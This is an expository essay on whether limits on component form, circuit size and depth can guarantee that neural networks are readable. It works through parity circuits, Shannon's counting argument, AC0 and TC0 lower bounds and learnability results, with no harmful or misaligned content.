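# Size and depth limits as a condition for readable neural networks

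## What a legibility guarantee is and why it needs a budget

A neural network is a program made of many small arithmetic units and the connections between them. Training automatically sets the strengths of these connections, called weights. The resulting networks can translate, write code and recognise images, but training produces no explanation of how they do it. Interpretability research tries to provide one, mostly by studying finished networks. A smaller line of work instead builds networks only from parts simple enough for a person to read each one.

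A component constraint is a rule on what each part of a network may do. Logic gate networks follow a very strict one. Every unit reads exactly two bits and applies one of the 16 possible logical functions of two bits, such as AND, OR or XOR. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) explains that during training, a unit computes a weighted blend of all 16 functions so that ordinary gradient methods can adjust it. After training, it keeps only the function with the largest weight. Weight-sparse transformers follow a looser rule. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and in a weight-sparse one, training forces nearly all the weights to exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code at OpenAI. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit has only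 a few connections.

Many of these parts are readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have an explanation of their own, which is not true of ordinary dense models. But a network can have millions of parts. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) reports that a network of 48,000 gates correctly classifies 51% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test that uses small photographs from ten classes, and that a network of 2.56 million gates correctly classifies 61%. A reader could check any single gate in a few seconds and still not know why the network labels a photograph of a frog as a cat.

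Lipton (2016) names both sides of this gap in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person can work through the whole computation on an input in reasonable time. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, because a long enough rule list or deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

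That suggests combining the component constraint with a budget, which is a numerical limit on the whole network. The budget can limit the network's size, its depth (the number of steps that must happen one after another) or its description length (the number of bits needed to specify it in some fixed language). The question here is whether a constraint and a budget together guarantee readability, and answering it requires some vocabulary from circuit theory.

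### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Each gate takes in some number of bits, called its fan-in, and outputs one bit. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. For neural networks, "size" may mean the number of connections or nonzero weights, so anyone setting a size limit has to specify what is being counted. If a network sends its data through the same layers repeatedly, its unrolled depth includes every pass.

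Description length is another separate quantity. Gao and colleagues note that it takes roughly L log N bits to specify which L of a network's N parameters are nonzero. A larger network can therefore need a longer description than a smaller one with the same number of nonzero weights, because there are more places those weights could be.

How much a depth limit restricts a circuit depends on fan-in, the number of inputs each gate can take. If every gate takes two bits, then at depth d at most 2^d inputs and 2^d − 1 gates can affect a given output bit, so limiting depth also limits size. With unlimited fan-in, depth no longer sets these limits, since a single OR gate can take a million bits at depth 1. Two standard classes of problems, AC0 and TC0, are defined using circuits with unlimited fan-in. AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND,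 OR and NOT gates. "Constant depth" means that the same depth limit holds for every input length, and "polynomial size" means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. TC0 is defined the same way but also allows gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. Such a gate is close to an artificial neuron, and theorists often use TC0 as a model of neural networks of limited depth.

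Interpretability researchers use the word "circuit" differently. In the essay *Zoom In*, it means a computational subgraph of a neural network, consisting of some features and the weights between them. The relevant kind here is the task circuit, the part of a trained network that suffices for one behaviour. Gao and colleagues find task circuits by pruning. They pick a narrow task, such as closing a Python string with the same quotation mark that opened it, and train an on/off switch for every node to keep both the error and the number of remaining nodes low. They fix each switched-off node at its average activation. For the quotation mark task, 12 nodes and 9 connections remain.

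A Boolean circuit is a complete specification that fixes the output for every possible input. A task circuit is an excerpt that works on one range of inputs while the rest of the network is held fixed. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. A task circuit may also have more than one valid interpretation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists all 56 candidate logic formulas of depth 3 for a tiny network that computes XOR, and four of them map validly onto the network. Someone can therefore understand a task circuit thoroughly and have a guarantee about very little of the whole model.

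### Sixteen bits of parity

Few constraints on components are stricter than requiring every part to be a NAND gate. A NAND gate reads two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise, which fully describes its behavior.

XOR, the function that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, takes four of these gates:

```
m = NAND(a, b)
p = NAND(a, m)
q = NAND(b, m)
XOR(a, b) = NAND(p, q)
```

If a and b are both 1, then m is 0, so p and q are 1 and the output is 0. If both are 0, p and q are also 1, so the output is again 0. If only a is 1, then m is 1, p is 0 and the output is 1. The case where only b is 1 is the same with p and q swapped. The longest path runs from an input through m, then p or q, to the last gate, so the depth is 3.

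The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones. To compute it for 16 bits, XOR them in pairs, then XOR the eight results in pairs, and continue until one bit is left. That takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 XOR blocks, or 60 NAND gates. There are four rounds of depth 3 each, so the depth is 12. (Feeding the bits in one after another takes the same 60 gates but a depth of 45.)

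The number of gates needed to compute parity depends heavily on which components are allowed, so a size figure means little unless it specifies them. *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits* (2015) restates a theorem of Schnorr's that the minimum for n bits is exactly 3(n − 1) gates when each gate may be any AND-type function, with inversions at its inputs and output not counted as gates. NAND is an AND-type function, so a NAND circuit for 16 bits needs at least 45 gates. *Simplifier* (2025), which describes a tool for shrinking circuits, states that n − 1 gates suffice if each gate may be any function of two bits, which is 15 gates for 16 bits. It also states that parity needs 2^(n−1) clauses if the circuit has to be one large AND of OR clauses, which is 32,768 clauses for 16 bits.

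Suppose someone receives the 60-gate circuit only as a wiring list. Each line is trivial, but none shows that the circuit computes parity, and swapping a few wires would generally produce a circuit that computes some other function with equally trivial gates. With enough NAND gates, a circuit can compute any function. The expression NAND(NAND(u, x), NAND(v, NOT x)) outputs u when x is 1 and v when x is 0, so it works as a selector. A circuit for any function of 16 bits can start with a list of the function's 65,536 output values. Selectors driven by the first input bit halve the list, selectors driven by the second halve what remains, and so on through all 16 bits until one value is left. This takes 65,535 selectors of three gates each, plus 18 gates for inverters and constants, for a total of 196,623 NAND gates at depth 35. Even if the values in the list come from coin tosses, the circuit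 meets a very strict constraint on its components, since each one is a NAND gate, yet for nearly every such list there is nothing to understand about the circuit beyond the list.

The component constraint therefore rules out no function. In a popular definition from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), an interpretable model obeys a domain-specific set of constraints that make it easier for humans to understand. The paper adds that a model that satisfies these constraints may still not be interpretable enough to use. The NAND example shows how far from interpretable such a model can be when the constraints apply only to its parts.

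### Which reader, and which questions

Legibility is the degree to which a reader can follow a network's computation and answer questions about it, so a claim of legibility needs to state both the reader and the questions. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) formally defines interpretability relative to a user. A function is interpretable to a user if translating its inputs into the user's terms and letting the user reason from them always gives the same result as running the function and translating its output. In principle any function is interpretable in this sense, so what a claim of interpretability means depends on the user it names. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) specifies a "bounded formal user" with a fixed vocabulary, a meaning for each word and a limited capacity to compute. Its example of what the limit excludes is a rule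 with a thousand conditions joined by "and", which no human can process even if it is well defined.

As for the questions, "legible" covers at least three different abilities, and a network can have one without the others.

A person may be able to carry out the computation, which Lipton calls simulatability. For the parity circuit, that means 60 table lookups, which would take five minutes at an assumed five seconds each. At the same pace, the logic gate network of 2.56 million gates would take about 148 days of continuous work. Lipton grants that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argues that, given the limits of human cognition, its meaning can vary by only several orders of magnitude. He also points out that a large model can require little work on any one input. A balanced decision tree of depth 20 has over a million leaves, yet each case passes through only 20 questions. Finding the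 actual human limit requires experiments with people.

Legibility can also mean that a person or a computer can efficiently answer precise questions about the model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study three such questions, or explanation queries. The first asks for the smallest number of input bits that must flip to change the answer. The second asks for the smallest part of the input that already settles the answer, and the third asks how many ways of filling in the unknown bits lead to a "yes". They define one class of models as strictly more interpretable than another, for a given query, if the query on the first class belongs to a lower complexity class than one for which it is hard on the second. They do not claim that this is the right notion of interpretability, but their results show that a model can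 be easy to carry out and still hard to answer some questions about. A perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, is one of the easiest models to carry out, and the smallest change that flips its answer is easy to find. Counting its "yes" completions, however, is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a large class of counting problems, and no efficient general method for those is known.

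Finally, the function may have a short description. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) treats the length as the minimum mental resources needed to understand the function, and counts a function as interpretable if its length falls below a threshold representing the reader's capacity. This is more a modelling assumption than a finding, since a short program can take a very long time to run.

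The parity circuit shows the difference between these abilities. A reader who knows that it outputs 1 for an odd number of ones can answer all three explanation queries immediately: any single flip changes the answer, no 15 bits settle it, and as long as any bit is unknown, exactly half of the completions give a 1. A reader who has only the wiring can evaluate the circuit just as well, but confirming by trial that it computes parity would take all 65,536 inputs, or 3.9 million gate evaluations. In practice an alert reader would notice the repeated block of four gates and finish in minutes, but the component constraint doesn't guarantee repeated blocks.

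### The form of a bound, and how one fails

A legibility bound has to look something like this:

> For every network that obeys constraint C and has size at most s and depth at most d, reader R can do task T with effort at most f(s, d).

A limit on description length can supplement or replace s and d. The reader's effort may be measured in minutes or computing steps, and a bound for human readers would also have to allow some rate of error.

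The most important part of the guarantee is "for every network". Gao and colleagues worked out three of their task circuits by hand, taking roughly a researcher-day for each, and they chose those three because they looked simple. This is good evidence that readable task circuits exist, but it does not establish how long the next one would take to read, let alone the whole model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* makes the corresponding point about inputs, that agreement between user and model on the training samples does not guarantee agreement on unseen ones.

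Some bounds of this form are easy to prove. Let C be "every gate reads two bits", let R be anyone who can look up a four-row table, and let T be computing the output on one given input. Then f is s, because the reader evaluates each gate once. Depth doesn't matter for a lone reader, but with enough helpers working in parallel, the task takes d rounds. So a guarantee is possible, but a useful one is difficult to get, and attempts can go wrong in several ways.

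The required work f may grow too fast. For example, under the same constraint, the task might be to decide whether the circuit ever outputs 1. Trying every input always works. A circuit of s two-input gates with one output bit can depend on at most s + 1 inputs, so this takes at most s × 2^(s+1) gate evaluations. This bound also holds for every circuit, but at 60 gates it is already about 10^20. A better method may stay below this bound on many circuits, but the guarantee would require a method that does so on all of them.

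The budget may also be too loose. A limit of 200,000 NAND gates, for example, excludes no function on 16-bit inputs, as the selector construction shows. Or it could count the wrong thing. With unlimited fan-in, the thousand-condition rule of Barbiero and colleagues is a single AND gate, with size 1 and depth 1. Counting connections gives a size of about 1,000, which is closer to how much the reader has to work through.

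The bound may also be sound and tight, but useful networks may exceed it. The logic gate networks above needed about fifty times as many gates to raise their accuracy from 51% to 61% on small photographs. Gao and colleagues find that sparser weights make their models more interpretable but less capable. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

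Barbiero and colleagues dispute that there is any such trade-off. They call it an artefact of model design, and report language models that match opaque equivalents while satisfying their formal conditions for interpretability. One of these conditions, on how a model may combine the concepts it shares with its user, can require the output to be a linear function of those concepts. The general design that satisfies this condition lets "an arbitrary learnable function" of all the remaining features set the slope and intercept, so red apples may get one line and green apples another. Their other conditions restrict what the output may depend on, and their premises mention the user's limited capacity. But linearity, like "only NAND gates", is a rule about form. It does not limit the size of the function that sets the line, and a reader who wanted to know why the model used that line would have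 to read that function as well.

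## How much a size limit rules out

With enough parts, a network can make up for almost any restriction on what each part does. Theorists call a type of network universal if it can represent every function of some kind, either exactly or as closely as anyone likes. Proofs of universality usually also give the number of parts required, and a size limit well above that number rules out none of these functions.

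### The price of universality

The simplest construction that can compute any Boolean function with two-input gates lists every input on which the output should be 1. Each entry is an AND of the n input bits or their inverses, and one large OR joins the entries. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) describes this as memorisation and says it takes O(n·2^n) gates, meaning at most a constant times n·2^n. Building the ANDs and the OR as trees of two-input gates gives a depth of roughly n + log n.

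A lookup circuit needs fewer gates if it shares parts. Suppose there are 20 inputs and each gate can compute any function of two bits. As in the 16-bit NAND example, a tree of three-gate selectors can do the lookup. The first 17 inputs control 131,071 selectors that pick one of 131,072 entries, each of which is a function of the last three inputs. Only 256 functions of three bits exist, so the circuit can build each one once and reuse it. About 394,000 gates at depth 37 are therefore enough to compute any function of 20 bits.

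Real-valued inputs can't be listed one by one, so proofs for neural networks divide the input space into cells. Lin and Jegelka (2018) do this for residual networks in *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*. A residual network carries a list of d numbers from block to block, and each block adds a correction. In their networks, each block has one neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the d numbers plus a constant, replaces it with 0 if it is negative (the ReLU rule), and adds multiples of the result back to the list. Only 2d + 1 numbers specify a block. They prove that for any integrable function of d real inputs and any ε above 0, some finite stack of these blocks, followed by a linear output layer, approximates the function so closely that the integral of the absolute difference is at most ε.

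The width is therefore one neuron per block, plus the d carried numbers, and a closer approximation requires more depth. With one input, the network first builds a staircase in which every interval has its own height, using three blocks per interval. It then works down from the top step, using one more block per interval to move that step to the target function's value there. In d dimensions, the number of blocks grows with the number of grid cells, which is on the order of 1/r^d for cells of size r. Ten divisions per axis make 100 cells for two inputs and 10^20 for twenty. Lin and Jegelka call this growth suboptimal and expect smoother functions to need far fewer blocks. They also cite a sharp limit on width. A plain ReLU network with at most d neurons per layer isn't universal at any depth, but d + 1 neurons per layer are enough.

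A different rule, used in monotone networks, forbids negative weights. If no neuron lowers its output when its inputs rise, the whole network doesn't either. A reader of a monotone house-price model therefore knows, without tracing the computation, that a larger house never gets a lower estimate. The rule excludes every function whose output ever falls as an input rises, whatever the size of the network, so it is an exception to the pattern seen with NAND gates.

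Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, ask whether monotone networks can represent all monotone functions. Those with ReLU neurons can't, because they compute only convex functions. Every such network differs from the square root function by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1. With threshold neurons, which work like perceptrons, two layers are not enough once there are two or more inputs, but four layers can fit any n data points consistent with a monotone function. This takes (d + 2)n neurons, where d is the number of inputs. The first layer compares each coordinate of the input with the same coordinate of each data point. The second detects which data points the input matches or exceeds in every coordinate, and the last two convert that into the right output.

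One construction approximates a monotone function of d inputs to within ε everywhere on the unit cube using (d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d neurons, where L limits how steeply the function can change. For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 neurons with two inputs and 1.2 × 10^16 with ten.

All of these constructions store the function as a table, with one entry per input, cell or data point. This table accounts for most of the network size that universality requires.

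Banning negative weights can also make some functions require far more neurons, so a restriction on components and a size limit can together provably exclude something useful. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function of d inputs that unrestricted threshold networks can approximate with polynomially many neurons. Monotone threshold networks need at least e^(d^α) neurons, for some constant α above 0, to get the error below 1/2. Rao (2026), in *Monotone circuit lower bounds from spread matchings*, proves a similar bound for the practical task of detecting whether everyone in one group can pair up with a compatible member of another, as with workers and jobs. For graphs with n vertices, circuits with only AND and OR gates need a number of gates exponential in √n to do this, while circuits that also have inverters need only polynomially many.

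### Shannon's counting argument

The tables show how many parts are enough. In 1949, Claude Shannon used only a counting argument to show that, for most Boolean functions, no construction can need far fewer.

A function that takes 20 bits and returns one bit has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and it can assign 0 or 1 to each of them independently. Specifying an arbitrary function of this kind therefore takes 1,048,576 bits, and there are 2^1,048,576 such functions.

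At most 2^24,000 circuits fit within a limit of 1,000 two-input gates, because 24,000 bits are enough to describe any one of them. Each gate takes 24 bits. Four bits specify which of the 16 functions of two bits it computes, and 10 bits specify the source of each of its two inputs, which is one of the 20 circuit inputs or one of the 1,000 gates (1,020 possibilities). The output needs no extra bits if the last gate always gives it. The count includes smaller circuits because idle gates can pad them out to 1,000.

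Each circuit computes exactly one function. Even if no two circuits of at most 1,000 gates computed the same function, together they would cover fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 of the functions of 20 bits.

The same argument works up to about 31,000 gates. At 30,000 gates, naming a source takes 15 bits, so describing a circuit takes 1,020,000 bits, fewer than the 1,048,576 needed to specify a function of 20 bits. Most such functions therefore need more than 30,000 gates, though none needs more than 394,000. For n inputs, the number of gates most functions need grows in proportion to 2^n/n.

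For networks with real-valued weights, the count needs one more condition, because a single real number can have unlimited digits. The count works if every weight has a fixed number of bits. Some theories instead limit the norm of the weights, a measure of their overall magnitude.

### What remains within the limit

Even a very large size limit excludes nearly every function. Describing the logic gate network of 2.56 million gates takes 48 bits per gate, or about 123 million bits, while describing an arbitrary function of 27 input bits takes 134 million. Networks of that size therefore compute almost none of the functions of 27 bits, and an even smaller share of the functions of a photograph, but this hasn't made them readable.

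A limit of 1,000 gates excludes the table with a million entries but still allows unreadable circuits. The selector construction can compute any function of ten bits with at most 781 gates, so a circuit within the limit could ignore ten of its 20 inputs and use the other ten to look up one of 1,024 stored coin tosses.

A typical function of 20 bits is a random table with no obvious use, but many of the functions people want fit easily within the size limit. The school methods take 47 gates to add two ten-bit numbers and about 520 to multiply them. Computing the parity of 20 bits takes 19 gates if XOR gates are allowed.

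*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists GPT-5 in its byline, states the general result that every efficiently computable function has a circuit of polynomial size and depth in which no part reads more than three inputs. Poggio calls this property compositional sparsity. A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and rewrites one cell of a tape at a time, can compute it in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits of input and output precision.

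The proof uses a textbook simulation that writes the tape as a row of cells and adds a new row beneath it for each of the T steps. The machine moves at most one cell per step, so each cell's content depends only on the three nearest cells in the row above, and a small, fixed group of gates can compute it. The machine can visit only about T cells in T steps, so roughly T² copies of this group reproduce the entire run. A more careful construction needs only about T log T gates. If T is polynomial, so is the number of gates. Poggio then replaces each gate with a few neurons to get a sparsely connected neural network.

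A polynomial size limit therefore rules out no efficiently computable function. In *A Perspective* (2026), Poggio extends this conclusion to AI, saying that any function an AI model computes must have a sparse form, "even if that structure is not explicit in the trained architecture".

The theorem offers little help in reading a network because it shows only that a sparse form exists. It gives no exponents or constants, and the sparse form can be enormous. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers by long multiplication takes about 320 gates, so a model with a billion eight-bit weights could turn into a circuit with about 300 billion gates for its multiplications alone. That circuit would be harder to read than the original model, even though each gate is simple.

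The 2026 essay also claims more than the theorem supports. It defines a compositionally sparse function as one with a graph of fixed depth, whereas the theorem gives a depth that grows polynomially. If each part reads at most three inputs, a graph of depth L can use at most 3^L input variables, so no fixed depth is enough to compute a function as simple as parity at every input length. The essay then predicts that people can prune the feed-forward layers of a transformer to a few weights per neuron with little loss of accuracy. It cites pruning experiments as support, but the prediction doesn't follow from the theorem, because the sparse circuit may be much deeper than the layer it replaces. Poggio's own construction replaces a neuron with r inputs by a circuit of adders whose depth grows with log r.

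### Why it is hard to prove that one function needs a large circuit

A polynomial limit would rule out any useful function that needs more than polynomially many gates. Many theorists expect 3-SAT to be such a function. It is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a long list of three-part conditions. Proving that 3-SAT needs that many gates would prove P ≠ NP, a famous open conjecture in computer science.

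A counting argument limits how many functions in a family can fit within a size limit, but it can't show whether a particular function fits. *Nearly optimal quantum circuits for Boolean oracles* (2026) states the argument for any family of functions. If it takes H bits to pick out one member, and the size limit allows descriptions of only (1 − ε)H bits, then at most a fraction 2^(−εH) of the family fits. For a family with a single member, H is 0 and the bound is 1, so it doesn't rule that function out.

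A proof that one function has no circuit within the limit has to show that every circuit within it gives a wrong answer on some input, and there may be 2^24,000 such circuits. Having the function's complete table doesn't make this easy. *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) describes the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, which asks whether a function with a given table has a circuit of at most s gates. Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and an efficient method for solving this problem would mean that they don't exist.

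Gate elimination is the main technique for proving lower bounds on the size of unrestricted circuits. Fixing one input bit to a constant makes some gates redundant. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input always outputs 0, so it can be removed, and the gates that read it can be simplified. If some choice always removes at least c gates and leaves a function of the same kind, repeating the step for all n inputs shows that the original circuit had at least about cn gates.

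The proven values of c are small. In *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, Yianni and Allahyar (2026) trace the records for explicit functions when gates may compute any function of two bits. A function that depends on all n inputs needs at least n − 1 gates to connect them. Stockmeyer and Paul proved 2.5n in 1977, and Blum proved 3n in 1984. No one exceeded 3n for more than thirty years. Li and Yang reached 3.1n in 2022, and in November 2026 Mishra and Santhanam reported 4n, minus a term of order log n. For 3-SAT itself, Yianni and Allahyar prove a bound of about 2.43n, where n is the length of the encoded formula in bits, compared with the simple bound of n − 1 for their encoding.

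With 20 inputs, 4n is 80 gates, while most functions of 20 bits need over 30,000. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) calls the results for general circuits "far from satisfactory" because of this gap. Theorists have proved exponential bounds for constant-depth circuits and for monotone ones. They have also found very hard functions among those that no one could compute in practice. *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size* (Chen, Hirahara and Ren, 2024) proves nearly the largest possible bound for a class of problems that allows exponential computing time.

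An OpenAI preprint of 24 November 2026 on matrix multiplication may change some of this, as it appears to contain a bound for general circuits that grows faster than n. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that the proof implies that checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates, for some constant a above 0. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Williams told New Scientist such problems had been "essentially a black hole" for research since the early 1970s. OpenAI's computer-checked proofs don't fully cover this bound. A separate preprint of 4 December states the bound but has not been peer reviewed.

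Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. That conjecture is about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication, and proving it doesn't settle how large Boolean circuits must be.

### Budgets in explicit numbers

Even if all these proofs hold up, a designer can't use them to decide where to set a limit. A growth rate describes how the number of gates rises as inputs get longer, but a trained network with a fixed input format has only one size, which is consistent with any growth rate. Some of the bounds also depend on unknown constants, and could be weak if those constants are small. If the α in Mikulincer and Reichman's bound were 0.1, the bound for a function of 1,000 inputs would be about 7 neurons. If the a in the duplicate-checking bound were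 0.1, the bound at a million inputs would exceed n by only about 35%.

To exclude anything of interest, a size limit has to specify the number of inputs, the kinds of parts allowed and the maximum number of parts. For 20 inputs and arbitrary two-input gates, a limit of 18 gates excludes every function that depends on all the inputs, and a limit of 394,000 excludes nothing. By Shannon's count, a limit of 60 gates excludes all but about one in 2^48 of the functions of ten input bits that a limit of 1,000 allows. Parity and addition still fit within 60 gates, but the school method of multiplication doesn't.

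At limits this tight, a budget starts to exclude arbitrary tables and also some useful methods. For most larger tasks, such as labelling photographs, nobody can prove how many gates are necessary. The available evidence comes from how well people can build or train networks within a stated limit. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a theorem, since a better method might succeed, but it does provide actual numbers.

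## Depth limits and the classes AC0 and TC0

Theorists can prove much more about circuits when depth is limited as well as size. They have proved that circuits with only a few layers need exponentially many gates to compute some simple functions, and that a computer can learn to predict the outputs of one class of shallow circuits from examples. Both results depend on which gates the circuits may use, as the parity of 16 bits shows.

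### One function in several gate vocabularies

A single OR of ANDs needs 32,768 ANDs to compute 16-bit parity, as many terms as the AND of ORs described earlier, even if inverted inputs don't count towards its size. Each AND must read all 16 bits, because if it left one out, flipping that bit would change the parity while the AND stayed on. Each AND is therefore on for exactly one input, and the OR needs one AND for every input with an odd number of ones, which is half of the 65,536 inputs.

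One more layer reduces the total to 73 gates. The circuit splits the bits into four blocks of four. For each block, eight ORs together test whether its parity is 1, and eight others test whether it is 0, for 64 ORs in total. The whole string has parity 1 for eight of the 16 combinations of block parities. Each of these eight combinations has one AND, which takes the 32 relevant ORs as inputs, and a final OR takes the eight ANDs as inputs.

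Threshold gates, the addition that defines TC0, bring the total down to 17 at depth 2 in the standard construction. The first 16 gates test whether at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 16 of the bits are on. The last gate adds the odd-numbered results, subtracts the even-numbered ones and tests whether the total is at least 1. With five ones in the string, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with six it is 0. (A gate that can't subtract can read inverted copies of the eight even-numbered results and use a threshold of nine.)

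With weighted inputs and more depth, five threshold gates are enough to compute whether the count is odd. The first gate tests whether the count is at least 16. The second subtracts 16 if the first gate is on, then tests whether at least 8 remain. The other three continue in the same way with 4, 2 and 1, so the last gate is on exactly when the count is odd.

| Allowed gates | Depth | Gates | Connections |
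|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, free inverted inputs | 2 | 32,769 | 557,056 |
| AND, OR, free inverted inputs | 3 | 73 | 520 |
| Threshold | 2 | 17 | 272 |
| Threshold, weighted | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| NAND of two bits | 12 | 60 | 120 |
| XOR of two bits | 4 | 15 | 30 |

A person can describe 16-bit parity in one sentence, "output 1 if the number of ones is odd." The sentence is short because the person already knows the concept "odd", and a designer who allowed 16-input parity gates would likewise need only one gate. Whether 16-bit parity fits within a budget of 100 gates at depth 2 therefore depends on which gates the designer allows.

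### Why AC0 excludes parity

The jump from 73 gates to 32,769 is a small case of a general trade-off between size and depth in circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, the kind used to define AC0. Håstad proved in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* that no circuit of depth k and size 2^(c·n^(1/(k−1))) computes the parity of n bits, where c = (1/10)^(k/(k−1)) and n is large enough for the chosen depth. The exponent grows in proportion to n at depth 2, √n at depth 3 and the cube root of n at depth 4. At any fixed depth, the size bound eventually exceeds every polynomial in n, so parity is outside AC0. A polynomial-size circuit for parity needs depth that grows roughly as log n / log log n.

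The proof removes one layer at a time. Suppose a depth-3 circuit computes the parity of 10,000 inputs, and is built as an OR of ANDs of ORs in which each bottom OR reads at most ten inputs. The proof sets most of the inputs to random values, leaving each one free with probability 1/100. Many gates become constant, because a single 1 fixes the output of an OR and a single 0 fixes the output of an AND. Håstad's main lemma shows that an OR of small ANDs can very probably replace each AND of small ORs. The new ORs merge with the OR above them, leaving a depth-2 circuit that computes parity, or its inverse, on the roughly 100 free inputs. But each bottom gate of a depth-2 parity circuit has to read every free input, and the bottom gates of this circuit read fewer than ten. For a deeper circuit, the proof repeats the step.

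The same method shows that majority, which outputs 1 when more than half the input bits are 1, needs exponentially many gates at constant depth. One threshold gate computes it, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. For each depth k, Håstad also gives functions that need only linearly many gates at depth k but exponentially many at depth k − 1. Setting the depth limit one layer too low can therefore make a small circuit impossible.

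At ordinary input sizes, the proven lower bounds are often far below the number of gates needed. The lecture notes *Lower bounds for constant-depth circuits* (Beame, 2008) show that parity at depth d needs at least 2^(n^(1/(d−1))/17) gates, which is four gates for a million bits at depth 5. *Top-Down Lower Bounds for Depth-Three Circuits* (Håstad, Jukna and Pudlák) gives a sharper bound of 2^(0.618√n) for depth 3. For 16 bits, this is six gates, compared with the 73 in the construction above. For 1,000 bits, it is about 760,000, which is large enough to rule out real designs.

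### What AC0 gives a reader

The weakness that keeps AC0 circuits from computing parity also makes them predictable. *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability* (Linial, Mansour and Nisan, 1993) derives a learning algorithm for these circuits from Håstad's lemma.

They write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a 1, so the parity of a set of bits is their product. Any Boolean function equals a weighted sum of such products, one for each subset of the inputs. The weight on a subset is the probability that the function agrees with that subset's parity on a random input, minus the probability that it disagrees. For example, the majority of three bits x, y and z is (x + y + z − xyz)/2. It agrees with x on three quarters of inputs and disagrees on one quarter, so x has weight ½. This polynomial has degree 3 because its largest product has three factors. The squares of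 the weights add up to 1 for every Boolean function.

If a small shallow circuit closely tracked the parity of a large set, it would nearly compute that parity, which such circuits can't compute. Each weight on a large set must therefore be small. Linial and colleagues prove the stronger claim that the squares of all these weights have a small sum. For a circuit with M gates and depth d, the squared weights on sets of more than t inputs add up to at most 2M·2^(−t^(1/d)/20). The function is then close to a polynomial containing only the smaller sets.

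The algorithm uses examples of the circuit's output on inputs chosen uniformly at random. For each subset of up to k inputs, it estimates the weight by averaging over the examples. To predict the output on a new input, it computes the weighted sum and takes the sign. With 100 inputs, there are 166,751 subsets of size at most three and about 19 trillion of size at most ten, so the running time depends mostly on k. For AC0, k needs to grow only as a power of log n, and the running time is about n raised to the power k. This is quasi-polynomial, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all of AC0.

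This is a legibility bound because it covers every circuit with the permitted gates, size and depth, and specifies the reader, the task and the resources required. The reader is a computer that sees random examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs and doesn't need to see its wiring. The task is to predict most outputs on further random inputs, with a stated chance of failure.

The bound does little, however, to help a person understand a circuit. The algorithm produces a long list of correlations, which may be harder to follow than the circuit. The bound's constants are also very large. For a circuit of 1,000 gates and depth 3, keeping the squared weight on sets larger than t below 5% requires a t of about 29 million. If the circuit has fewer inputs than that, the lemma excludes no subsets.

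The guarantee also holds only when every input bit is an independent fair coin toss. Later algorithms allow independent bits with unequal odds, but the pixels of a photograph or the letters of a sentence depend on one another. Random pixels look like static, so a learner that predicts a classifier well on them may still predict it poorly on pictures of frogs. The learner can also miss rare cases. A circuit that outputs 1 only when 50 particular bits are all on does so for about one in 10^15 random inputs, so a learner that always predicts 0 is almost perfectly accurate without having learned when the circuit outputs 1.

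### What TC0 can hide

Adding threshold gates probably removes this guarantee. Naor and Reingold (2004), in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, describe pseudorandom functions in TC0. Anyone with a function's secret key can compute its outputs easily, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the function from a table of coin tosses, even if the algorithm can choose inputs and see their outputs.

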